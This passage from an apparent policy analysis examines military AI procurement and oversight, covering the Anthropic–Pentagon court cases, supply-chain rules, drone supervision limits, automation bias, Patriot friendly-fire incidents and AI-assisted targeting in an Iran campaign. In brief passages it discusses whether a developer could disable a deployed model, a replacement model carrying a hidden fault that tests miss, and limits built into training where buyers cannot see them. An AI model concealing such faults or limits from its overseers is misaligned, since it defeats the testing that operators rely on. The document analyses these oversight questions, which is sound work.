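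Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even outside defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei an email that appeared to include revised contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here".

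### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and a challenge under one of them has to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore brought two cases, one there and one in California.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in late March. The government then removed the risk labels from Anthropic and took steps to let its employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process.

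Her ruling also covered how much control a developer keeps over a deployed model. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own, and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, the company must train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each replacement without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic.

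This evidence counters the fear of a remote off switch. It is less reassuring about the next model, because Anthropic trains each replacement and tests might miss a hidden fault. The Pentagon faces the same risk with every supplier whose model it can't inspect, so the risk is a better reason to demand stronger testing rights from all of them than to exclude one.

The Washington appeals court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a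 fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson called the decision "a spectacular overreach".

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude posed a national security risk covered by the law. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers people who sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. The result depended partly on the majority's reading of "manipulate" to include skilfully controlling something and "deny" to include declining to allow something, neither of which requires a bad motive.

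Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant hostile and deceptive acts. She warned that on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the same concern, though CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. If an open contractual limit can get a company excluded, a developer that still wants limits may have a reason to build them into the model's training instead, where a buyer would find them harder to see.

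On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Lin's ruling rejects the government-wide ban, but the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its own supply chain.

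Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and a military that can't accept a supplier's terms can decline to buy.

### How other developers settled

The other developers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns.

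OpenAI announced its own deal, which reportedly included a "safety layer", hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was describing a rival's contract during a dispute, so his account is weak evidence of what the contract contains. Whether the layer limits anything depends on technical details, such as whether it can block a request, and on who can switch it off. A layer that could block requests would restrict the military more in practice than Anthropic's usage policy did.

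Some staff at these companies disagreed with their employers' choices. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Google had handled a similar disagreement more quietly. More than 3,000 of its employees asked it to cancel its work on Project Maven, which used AI to label objects in drone footage. Google kept working on the contract but didn't seek a follow-on contract, and over the next three years it won other defence and intelligence work. Trope adds that many federal contracts require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, so Google probably couldn't have stopped midway. Some newer kinds of agreement, which the Pentagon increasingly uses for AI, don't have to include that requirement.

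### The January 2026 strategy

The demand on Anthropic became general policy on 9 January, when Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole department (Department of War, 2026). The strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. It also directed the department to use models free from usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications".

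The strategy requires vendors to enable the military to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that aren't in statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers". Much of Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive some of its requirements for weapons, though the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

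Hegseth's stated reason was that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That may be right for software that drafts supply requests, but it is much harder to defend for software that recommends targets. The strategy covers both, and one of its projects would develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The strategy also requires programme managers to insist on open interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. Such interfaces help an army keep control because they make a model easier to replace, which puts the army in a stronger position to refuse an update.

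### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

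The word "capability" makes this requirement stricter than a promise not to switch the model off. If the Pentagon runs its own copy of a model, the developer may have no such capability, as Lin found with Claude. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off even if the contract forbids it, so the only sure way to comply would be to move the model to computers the developer doesn't control.

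The memorandum is less clear about whether a usage limit breaks the rule. Anthropic would have no technical way to stop the Pentagon from using Claude in a weapon, but it could try to enforce its contract in court. An official could argue that this counts as a capability to prevent use. The memorandum also doesn't define "materially modify".

The rule helps protect against silent updates, but it could cause problems when a developer discovers a dangerous fault in a model already in use. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes the memorandum as preventing a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own. A sensible contract would therefore name an official whom the developer can reach at any hour and require the developer to report serious faults promptly. The memorandum doesn't require either, and it has no specific terms on training-data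 records or rights to retrain, which an agency would still have to negotiate.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors, so a model inside another company's product isn't exempt. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Agencies also had until 3 October to change their purchasing processes so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from more than one vendor.

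*Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed. *Harden It or Ship It?*, from the law firm Ward & Berry, argues that the memorandum and an executive order signed three days earlier give contractors competing instructions to make AI more secure and to deliver it faster.

### One buyer for uncrewed systems

Hegseth also changed who buys drones. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), signed on 29 June, puts one manager in charge of most uncrewed systems. The post covers smaller drones, ground robots, boats, underwater vehicles, counter-drone systems and the AI and swarming software that controls them, but not existing major programmes. The manager reports to the deputy secretary and, on purchases of these systems, outranks everyone except him and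 Hegseth.

For the tank-hunting drone, this one manager could decide whether the programme enters formal development, choose the office that writes its contract, set its safety certification standards, oversee its operational tests and decide when it is ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

Combining these powers could improve control. A manager who buys thousands of drones can insist that every supplier provide logs, open interfaces and a way to reinstall the previous software. But the same manager must both deliver drones quickly and judge whether they are ready, under a memo that calls speed of execution "paramount". That makes independent testing more valuable, but the Pentagon has been cutting the office that oversees operational testing. The memo does not remove the senior review for autonomous weapons. The policy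 chief still leads on policy, but must coordinate anything about uncrewed systems with the manager.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memo of 30 November. The memo sets deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's purchasing powers and 7 January for nominating a commander. The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

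Creating a command that helps buy drones and prepare forces to use them requires legislation. If Congress doesn't act, the planners write, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Such a command could pass reports of failures to engineers quickly, but it might also be reluctant to reject a drone it had chosen itself.

### What fits into 30 days

Testing a planning model on 100 scenarios takes 3,000 runs. If an officer needs ten minutes to judge each plan, grading them all would take 500 hours, or just over three weeks for four officers working 40 hours a week. That would fit within the Pentagon's 30 days but leave about a week to investigate failures and no time to repeat the tests on a corrected model. If three vendors each released four models a year, the same officers would spend about 37 weeks a year grading.

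More graders would shorten this at little cost to a department of that size. Other checks are harder to speed up. Reviewing training records is possible only if the developer has kept them and is willing to share them. Running a model in shadow mode takes as long as the operations it shadows.

Adopting models quickly also has advantages. A new model may fix failures in the old one, and an army that can adopt models quickly can also leave a supplier quickly. The Anthropic dispute showed the danger of relying on one company, whichever side was to blame, because Hegseth wanted to stop using Claude but still needed up to six months of service from it. Having several suppliers reduces that danger but requires more testing. An open interface lets a replacement model connect to the same databases and tools, but the replacement may respond differently to the same instructions.

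An army could get much of the benefit of both fast deployment and thorough testing by updating the model for each use on a separate schedule. It could put a new model to work on supply plans within 30 days, while the old one kept recommending targets until testers had finished checking the new one. The contract would have to guarantee that the old version stayed available, perhaps for a year. The January strategy seems to allow this, because it requires a schedule that makes deployment within 30 days possible but doesn't require every model to be replaced by then. However, it also tells officials to measure how fast they deploy and to base future funding mainly on usage and mission impact, so a programme that kept an old model for safety could appear to be falling behind.

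## Supervising a system in operation

A drone can still make a mistake after an army has tested its model, reviewed it and kept the right to refuse updates. The last protection is an operator who catches the mistake. The operator must be able to see what the drone is doing and understand what it will do next, and needs time to decide and a working way to stop it.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an army fields a system. That seems right about screens and radio links but less so about training and staffing, which an army can still change.

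The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) sets three requirements for the interface of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by making clear which actions they have to take and which the weapon will take. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to use the interface. However, the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

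### How each part of supervision fails

An operator may see the model's conclusion instead of the evidence for it. If the screen replaces the video with a symbol labelled "tank", the operator can't see that the vehicle is actually a digger. Even with a clear picture, the operator may not know whether the drone is only tracking a vehicle or about to attack it.

An operator often has less time to call off an attack than the drone's speed and distance suggest. A drone diving at 50 metres a second from 500 metres away hits its target in 10 seconds. If it can't pull up in the last 100 metres, the operator has 8 seconds to stop it. If the video arrives a second late and the abort command takes another second to reach the drone, the operator has 6 seconds to notice a mistake, decide and press the button. The drone should also confirm that it received the command, because otherwise the operator can't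 tell whether it is breaking off or never got the order.

### Six seconds for each alert

If one operator supervises 20 drones and each raises an alert every two minutes, the operator gets ten alerts a minute. That allows six seconds for each alert and leaves no time to look at the map or talk to the commander.

If ten alerts arrive each minute and a proper check takes 10 seconds, the operator can check only six of them, and after half an hour 120 alerts are waiting. Even an operator who needs only five seconds will often be late, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of 12.5 seconds before the operator looks at one, and by then a diving drone has already hit its target.

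The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how many drones one operator can supervise. If each check takes 20 seconds and the army wants the operator busy no more than 70 percent of the time, the limit is 0.7 × 120/20, or about four drones. Engineers can raise the limit by having the drones send fewer alerts, but then the operator will never see some mistakes. The Pentagon hopes to have one person command a large mixed fleet, and whether that works depends heavily on which alerts its engineers leave out.

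### Approving attacks and vetoing them

The kind of supervision determines what happens to an unanswered alert. Suppose each alert proposes an attack and expires if the operator doesn't reach it within the minute. If each check takes 10 seconds, the operator examines six of the ten proposals in the first minute and misses four. If the weapon needs approval for each attack, those four vehicles escape, and some may be real tanks. If the operator can only veto attacks, four drones attack vehicles that nobody has checked.

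Letting an operator veto attacks makes more sense when missing a target would be a disaster, as with a missile heading for a ship, and requiring approval makes more sense when a wrongful attack would be worse, as with a vehicle that might be an ambulance. But the difference shrinks if the operator is overloaded. An operator with six seconds per alert may start approving everything, and the drones will then attack the same vehicles they would have attacked if the operator had a veto and never used it.

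### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's advice more readily than its reliability justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. A fairly reliable machine strengthens this bias because its operator gets used to agreeing with it. If a model is right about 294 of 300 alerts, the operator has only six chances to catch an error.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on how people use such advice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's and practised five times with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some or all of the distinguishing features hidden.

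After giving an answer, participants usually saw a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and this adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The suggestion was randomly right or wrong. These three variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no suggestion.

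People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who were confident in their own ability were less likely to switch. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time on AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. People followed a human described as well tested more often than an AI described the same way, but they followed an AI described as still in testing more often than a human described as still in training.

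A person who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the AI's advice well, so switching isn't the same as automation bias, and accuracy is a more useful measure. Among people who had done badly in practice, good use of the advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could lead them to rely on a system more without making them better at spotting its errors.

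It is uncertain whether soldiers behave the same way as the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft in the military, and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. But no survey can reproduce years of military training, which may teach people either to question a system or to trust it.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Yet the same people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. This is sensible for fact-checking, where somebody can correct an article later, but in a weapon it would remove the human check on errors the AI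 makes with confidence.

### The Tornado

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system made an error of that kind in 2003. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s, recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard. Safeguard was built to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

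The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the shooting down of a British Tornado by a Patriot crew in the early hours of 23 March. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The crew's equipment sent the usual electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and the Patriot missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

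Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its failure to identify itself. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

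The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than 10 seconds according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two sources may be counting from different moments. The crew had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, and the crew had little information to judge whether it was.

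### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. A launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

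The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's different account, in which two Patriot batteries and their command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre deliberately ordered two missiles launched.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If Hawley is right, the standby arrangement was a poor stop control because its effect depended on a setting the officer wasn't thinking about. A display warning him that "ready" meant "fire" might have prevented the launch, and the directive's current interface rule seems to require something like it. If Central Command is right, the crews treated agreement between similar radars as independent confirmation. In that case, a different kind of sensor might have helped, but a clearer button would not have.

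### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile, so even a very low error rate would have mattered. Mistaking one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets, compared with nine real ones. The panel also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

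The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander who reviewed it added that every aircrew should check their identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn of every kind of failure in that equipment. The Defense Science Board called for fixing the identification system, sharing the air picture better, and giving operators more control through software, displays and training.

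Training had narrowed for years. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley and his colleagues recommended rethinking the operator's role and developing much more expert crews.

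The Army was slow to apply these lessons. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in a later test of software meant to fix the problems. The Army started teaching crews to question the system's classifications but didn't lengthen training much. By 2017 Hawley doubted that people could supervise such systems reliably at all, and wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated.

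That may be too pessimistic. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system and finds that training and doctrine can either build in automation bias or reduce it, though mishaps remain possible, especially under stress. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a mishap in December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US jet over the Red Sea. A more recent friendly-fire case in Kuwait is weaker evidence about automation because sources disagree about what fired. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, but anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

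### When communications fail

The battery that shot down the Tornado was short of communications as well as time. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. But its operators were beside the weapon and could still decide not to fire. When a drone loses its link to its operators, nobody can stop it, and it does whatever engineers programmed it to do beforehand.

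| Programmed response | If the link fails for 20 seconds | If the enemy jams the whole mission |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The army loses an attack that an operator could soon have supervised again | Nobody is attacked without supervision, but jamming defeats the drone |
| Loiter | The operator picks up where they left off | The drone runs low on power and needs another fallback |
| Continue on the last order | The drone may hit something that the operator would have vetoed | The drone can finish its task, but nobody can call it off if the crew surrenders |

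When a drone loses its link to its operator, loitering for a short time and then aborting is probably the best default, but engineers have to choose when that response starts. The drone usually detects the loss when a regular signal from the operator fails to arrive. If it reacts to one missed signal, any hill that briefly blocks the link will interrupt the mission, but if it waits for 30 seconds, it may complete an attack before it detects that nobody is supervising it.

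Letting a weapon continue after it loses contact with its operator is easier to defend when the operator has already chosen a particular target. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, according to Just Security, operators chose targets on Russian airfields and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could likewise pursue a target that an operator had already selected. By contrast, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator, so letting it continue means letting it make new decisions.

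Outsiders may struggle to tell afterwards whether an operator or the weapon selected a target. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that could attack without a data link, and some analysts called them fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says that an operator is meant to carry out every strike. An operator could have selected the target before losing contact, so an attack without a data link wouldn't prove that the drone was fully autonomous.

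Losing the link may also change a weapon's class under the Pentagon's directive. Operators must be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon even after a failure, and the Department of Defense counts failures caused by jamming. Under a literal reading, a drone that keeps choosing targets after losing its link isn't operator-supervised, however good its controls were before. This could matter for drones that defend a convoy, because they are exempt from senior review only if they are operator-supervised.

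### Missile defence and attack

Many officers argue that supervision is too slow for modern war, and they have a good case when the threat is ballistic missiles. Hawley, who has doubts about automation, accepts that intercepting such missiles is too complicated and too fast for a person to direct each step. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own permission for every shot. Getting permission often takes too long against a ballistic missile, and Hawley thinks the rule removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done. A massed attack leaves even less time. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, there are three seconds for each. For drones, the other common argument against requiring an operator's permission is that jamming can block communication.

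The usual reply is that defence differs from attack. A crew defending a base can't choose when missiles arrive, but it can stay beside its weapon and control it without a long radio link. It is also shooting at equipment, not people. An army that sends drones to hunt vehicles can usually choose the time and place, and can wait if its link fails. The directive's exemptions for supervised defence against sudden or massed attacks reflect this difference.

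Ramos draws a related line between settings, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat. The Patriot incidents suggest that using them in the air is less safe than he implies. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines these incidents alongside three airliners that air defences shot down: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. The better reason for letting a system fire without approval is that a person has no time to give it, and this has to be true of the particular target. It was probably true of the ballistic missiles in 2003, but the British inquiry found that a little more time would probably have saved the Tornado.

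Some attacks are urgent. Destroying a mobile missile launcher before it fires may be the most effective missile defence, and the launcher may be in the open for only five minutes. That is still long enough for an operator with a working link to look carefully at one picture, provided the operator isn't also watching 19 other drones.

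## Human judgement in targeting decisions

An operator with a clear picture and plenty of time can still approve an attack on a school if it appears on the target list as a barracks. In a large air campaign, headquarters staff may have put a building on that list years before anyone fires at it. Software now helps them compile the list and rank the targets.

### The joint targeting cycle

US forces choose and attack targets through a process called the joint targeting cycle. Joint Publication 3-60 (2018), the last public edition of the doctrine behind it, divides the cycle into six phases.

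In the first phase, the commander sets the objective and the limits on pursuing it, such as not attacking power stations. A language model can summarise intelligence or draft options, but a person has to decide whether protecting ships justifies extending the war to a new province.

The second phase is target development. Analysts look for things whose loss would serve the objective, such as a fuel depot that supplies the missile launchers. They establish what the depot does and who else uses it, enter it in a database and rank it against other targets. AI can help with nearly all of this, by detecting lorries in satellite pictures, combining those detections with intercepted messages and suggesting an order of attack. In March 2026 a defence official described how staff might give a generative AI system a list of targets and ask which to strike first, with people vetting the answer, according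 to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026).

A mistake in target development can persist through every later stage. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page US manual on the subject, which warns in bold type that careless work can cause strategic damage. The law is stricter and requires the people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

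Planners then match the depot with a weapon, a fuse and an aiming point, in a step called weaponeering. This is mostly calculation, so it suits software. But planners also have a legal duty to choose methods that limit civilian harm. A smaller warhead used at three in the morning might destroy the fuel without killing anyone in the workshop next door, but a program will find that option only if someone has programmed it to search for ways to reduce civilian harm.

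In the fourth phase, the commander approves targets and assigns forces to attack them. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be in the workshop, but it can't determine how many deaths destroying the depot would justify. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls proportionality a subjective assessment that requires human judgement.

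Units plan and carry out the attack in the fifth phase. If a target moves or appears suddenly, they use a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For a missile launcher, this means noticing it, locating it precisely, following it, choosing how to attack it, firing, and checking the result. In *Targeting at Machine Speed*, Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, describes where AI could speed up this sequence and the Army's own version (decide, detect, deliver, assess). He wants human judgement to anchor both. Until the weapon hits, people must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

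The last phase is assessment. Staff compare pictures from before and after the strike, decide whether to attack the depot again, and ideally find out what else they hit. A program can measure burnt ground quickly, but someone may have to talk to witnesses to learn who was in the workshop.

Additional Protocol I places the duties to verify and take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people, but it doesn't forbid them from using a machine's estimate. According to a CNN report carried by ABC17 News, the law sets no explicit limit on where a military may use AI in the sequence leading to an attack. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, notes reports that the Pentagon has used AI in Iran to evaluate whether attacks would be legal. It is sensible to use software to check a target against a list of hospitals, but using it to decide that 12 expected deaths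 are not excessive is much harder to justify, because the commander must be able to defend that judgement personally.

### The unpublished revision of Joint Publication 3-60

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its military targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg revealed its contents on 25 June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays her report that current procedures rely on a human operator to initiate each action, while the new edition envisages AI starting some steps under human supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the phrase that attracted attention, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

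Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine moves people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. The quoted words don't establish that, because "actions" could mean many things. AI might send a drone to look again at the depot, start an estimate of civilian harm, or prepare orders for an aircraft, and a person could correct a mistake in any of these before anyone is hurt. AI might also assign a missile and launch it unless somebody objects, which would give a person only a veto over the attack. Outsiders can't tell whether the doctrine provides for this without reading the full text.

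Officials have denied that AI decides whether to attack. One told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools don't select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. Amoussou reports that a Joint Staff representative described the revision as several years' work that drew on lessons from operations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite a March statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the Iran war as head of Central Command, that humans make the final decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Congress a similar assurance.

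These statements are compatible with the new doctrine if AI starts only the preparatory steps. They also describe present practice, while doctrine guides what forces will do later. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's AI chief in 2024, was more candid about the future. At a government symposium that year, he raised the question of whether a human would always be in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore". He told The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable for how the technology functions.

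The US Air Force released its own targeting publication, AFDP 3-60, on 1 May. According to the Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), it incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions. It adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm, clarifies how targets move through the six stages of the air tasking cycle, and defines "target custody", which broadly means keeping track of a target. The newsletter's summary doesn't mention AI in targeting, although its summary does for a publication on weapons of mass destruction released the same day. The civilian-harm requirements could matter more in practice than the sentence about AI initiating actions, since they apply whether a person or a program proposed the target.

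### AI in the Iran war

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise targets. President Trump had ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology the day before the campaign began.

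Maven puts information from many sources on a shared digital map and helps staff manage targets from discovery to attack. Every US regional command uses it, and in March the Pentagon moved to give it stable funding as a permanent programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Manson says more than 179 data feeds flow into it. She puts its capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These figures measure how many candidate targets the staff could process, not how many they would attack.

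Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that Maven supported more than 1,000 strikes in those first 24 hours. Neither figure shows how many of Claude's suggested targets US forces attacked.

If US forces did make 1,000 attacks in a day, the average interval was

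86,400 seconds / 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

People would have had 86 seconds to consider each attack only if one team had reviewed all of them, one after another, on the day. If 100 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have handled 10 attacks and had 2 hours 24 minutes for each. Staff had probably also examined many fixed targets, such as airfields, long before the war. The number of attacks on the first day was also unusually high. Cooper reported 5,500 targets struck by about 11 March, an average of around 460 a day.

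A better measure is the staff time available for each target. If 50 analysts work 8 hours each to review 1,000 targets between them, each target gets 24 minutes of an analyst's time. If four lawyers working the same hours must also check all 1,000, each target gets less than two minutes of a lawyer's time. An army can therefore truthfully report a long total review time per target even though one essential check is very short. To find that check, investigators would need to know how many people did each job as well as how many missiles US forces fired.

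### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 175 or more, while other reports put it at more than 165. Many of the dead were children, about 120 by one estimate.

The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and its building had once been part of the base. Just Security reports that at some point between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. By February 2026, anyone could see from public satellite images that the building had a civilian use, and the school had had an online presence for years.

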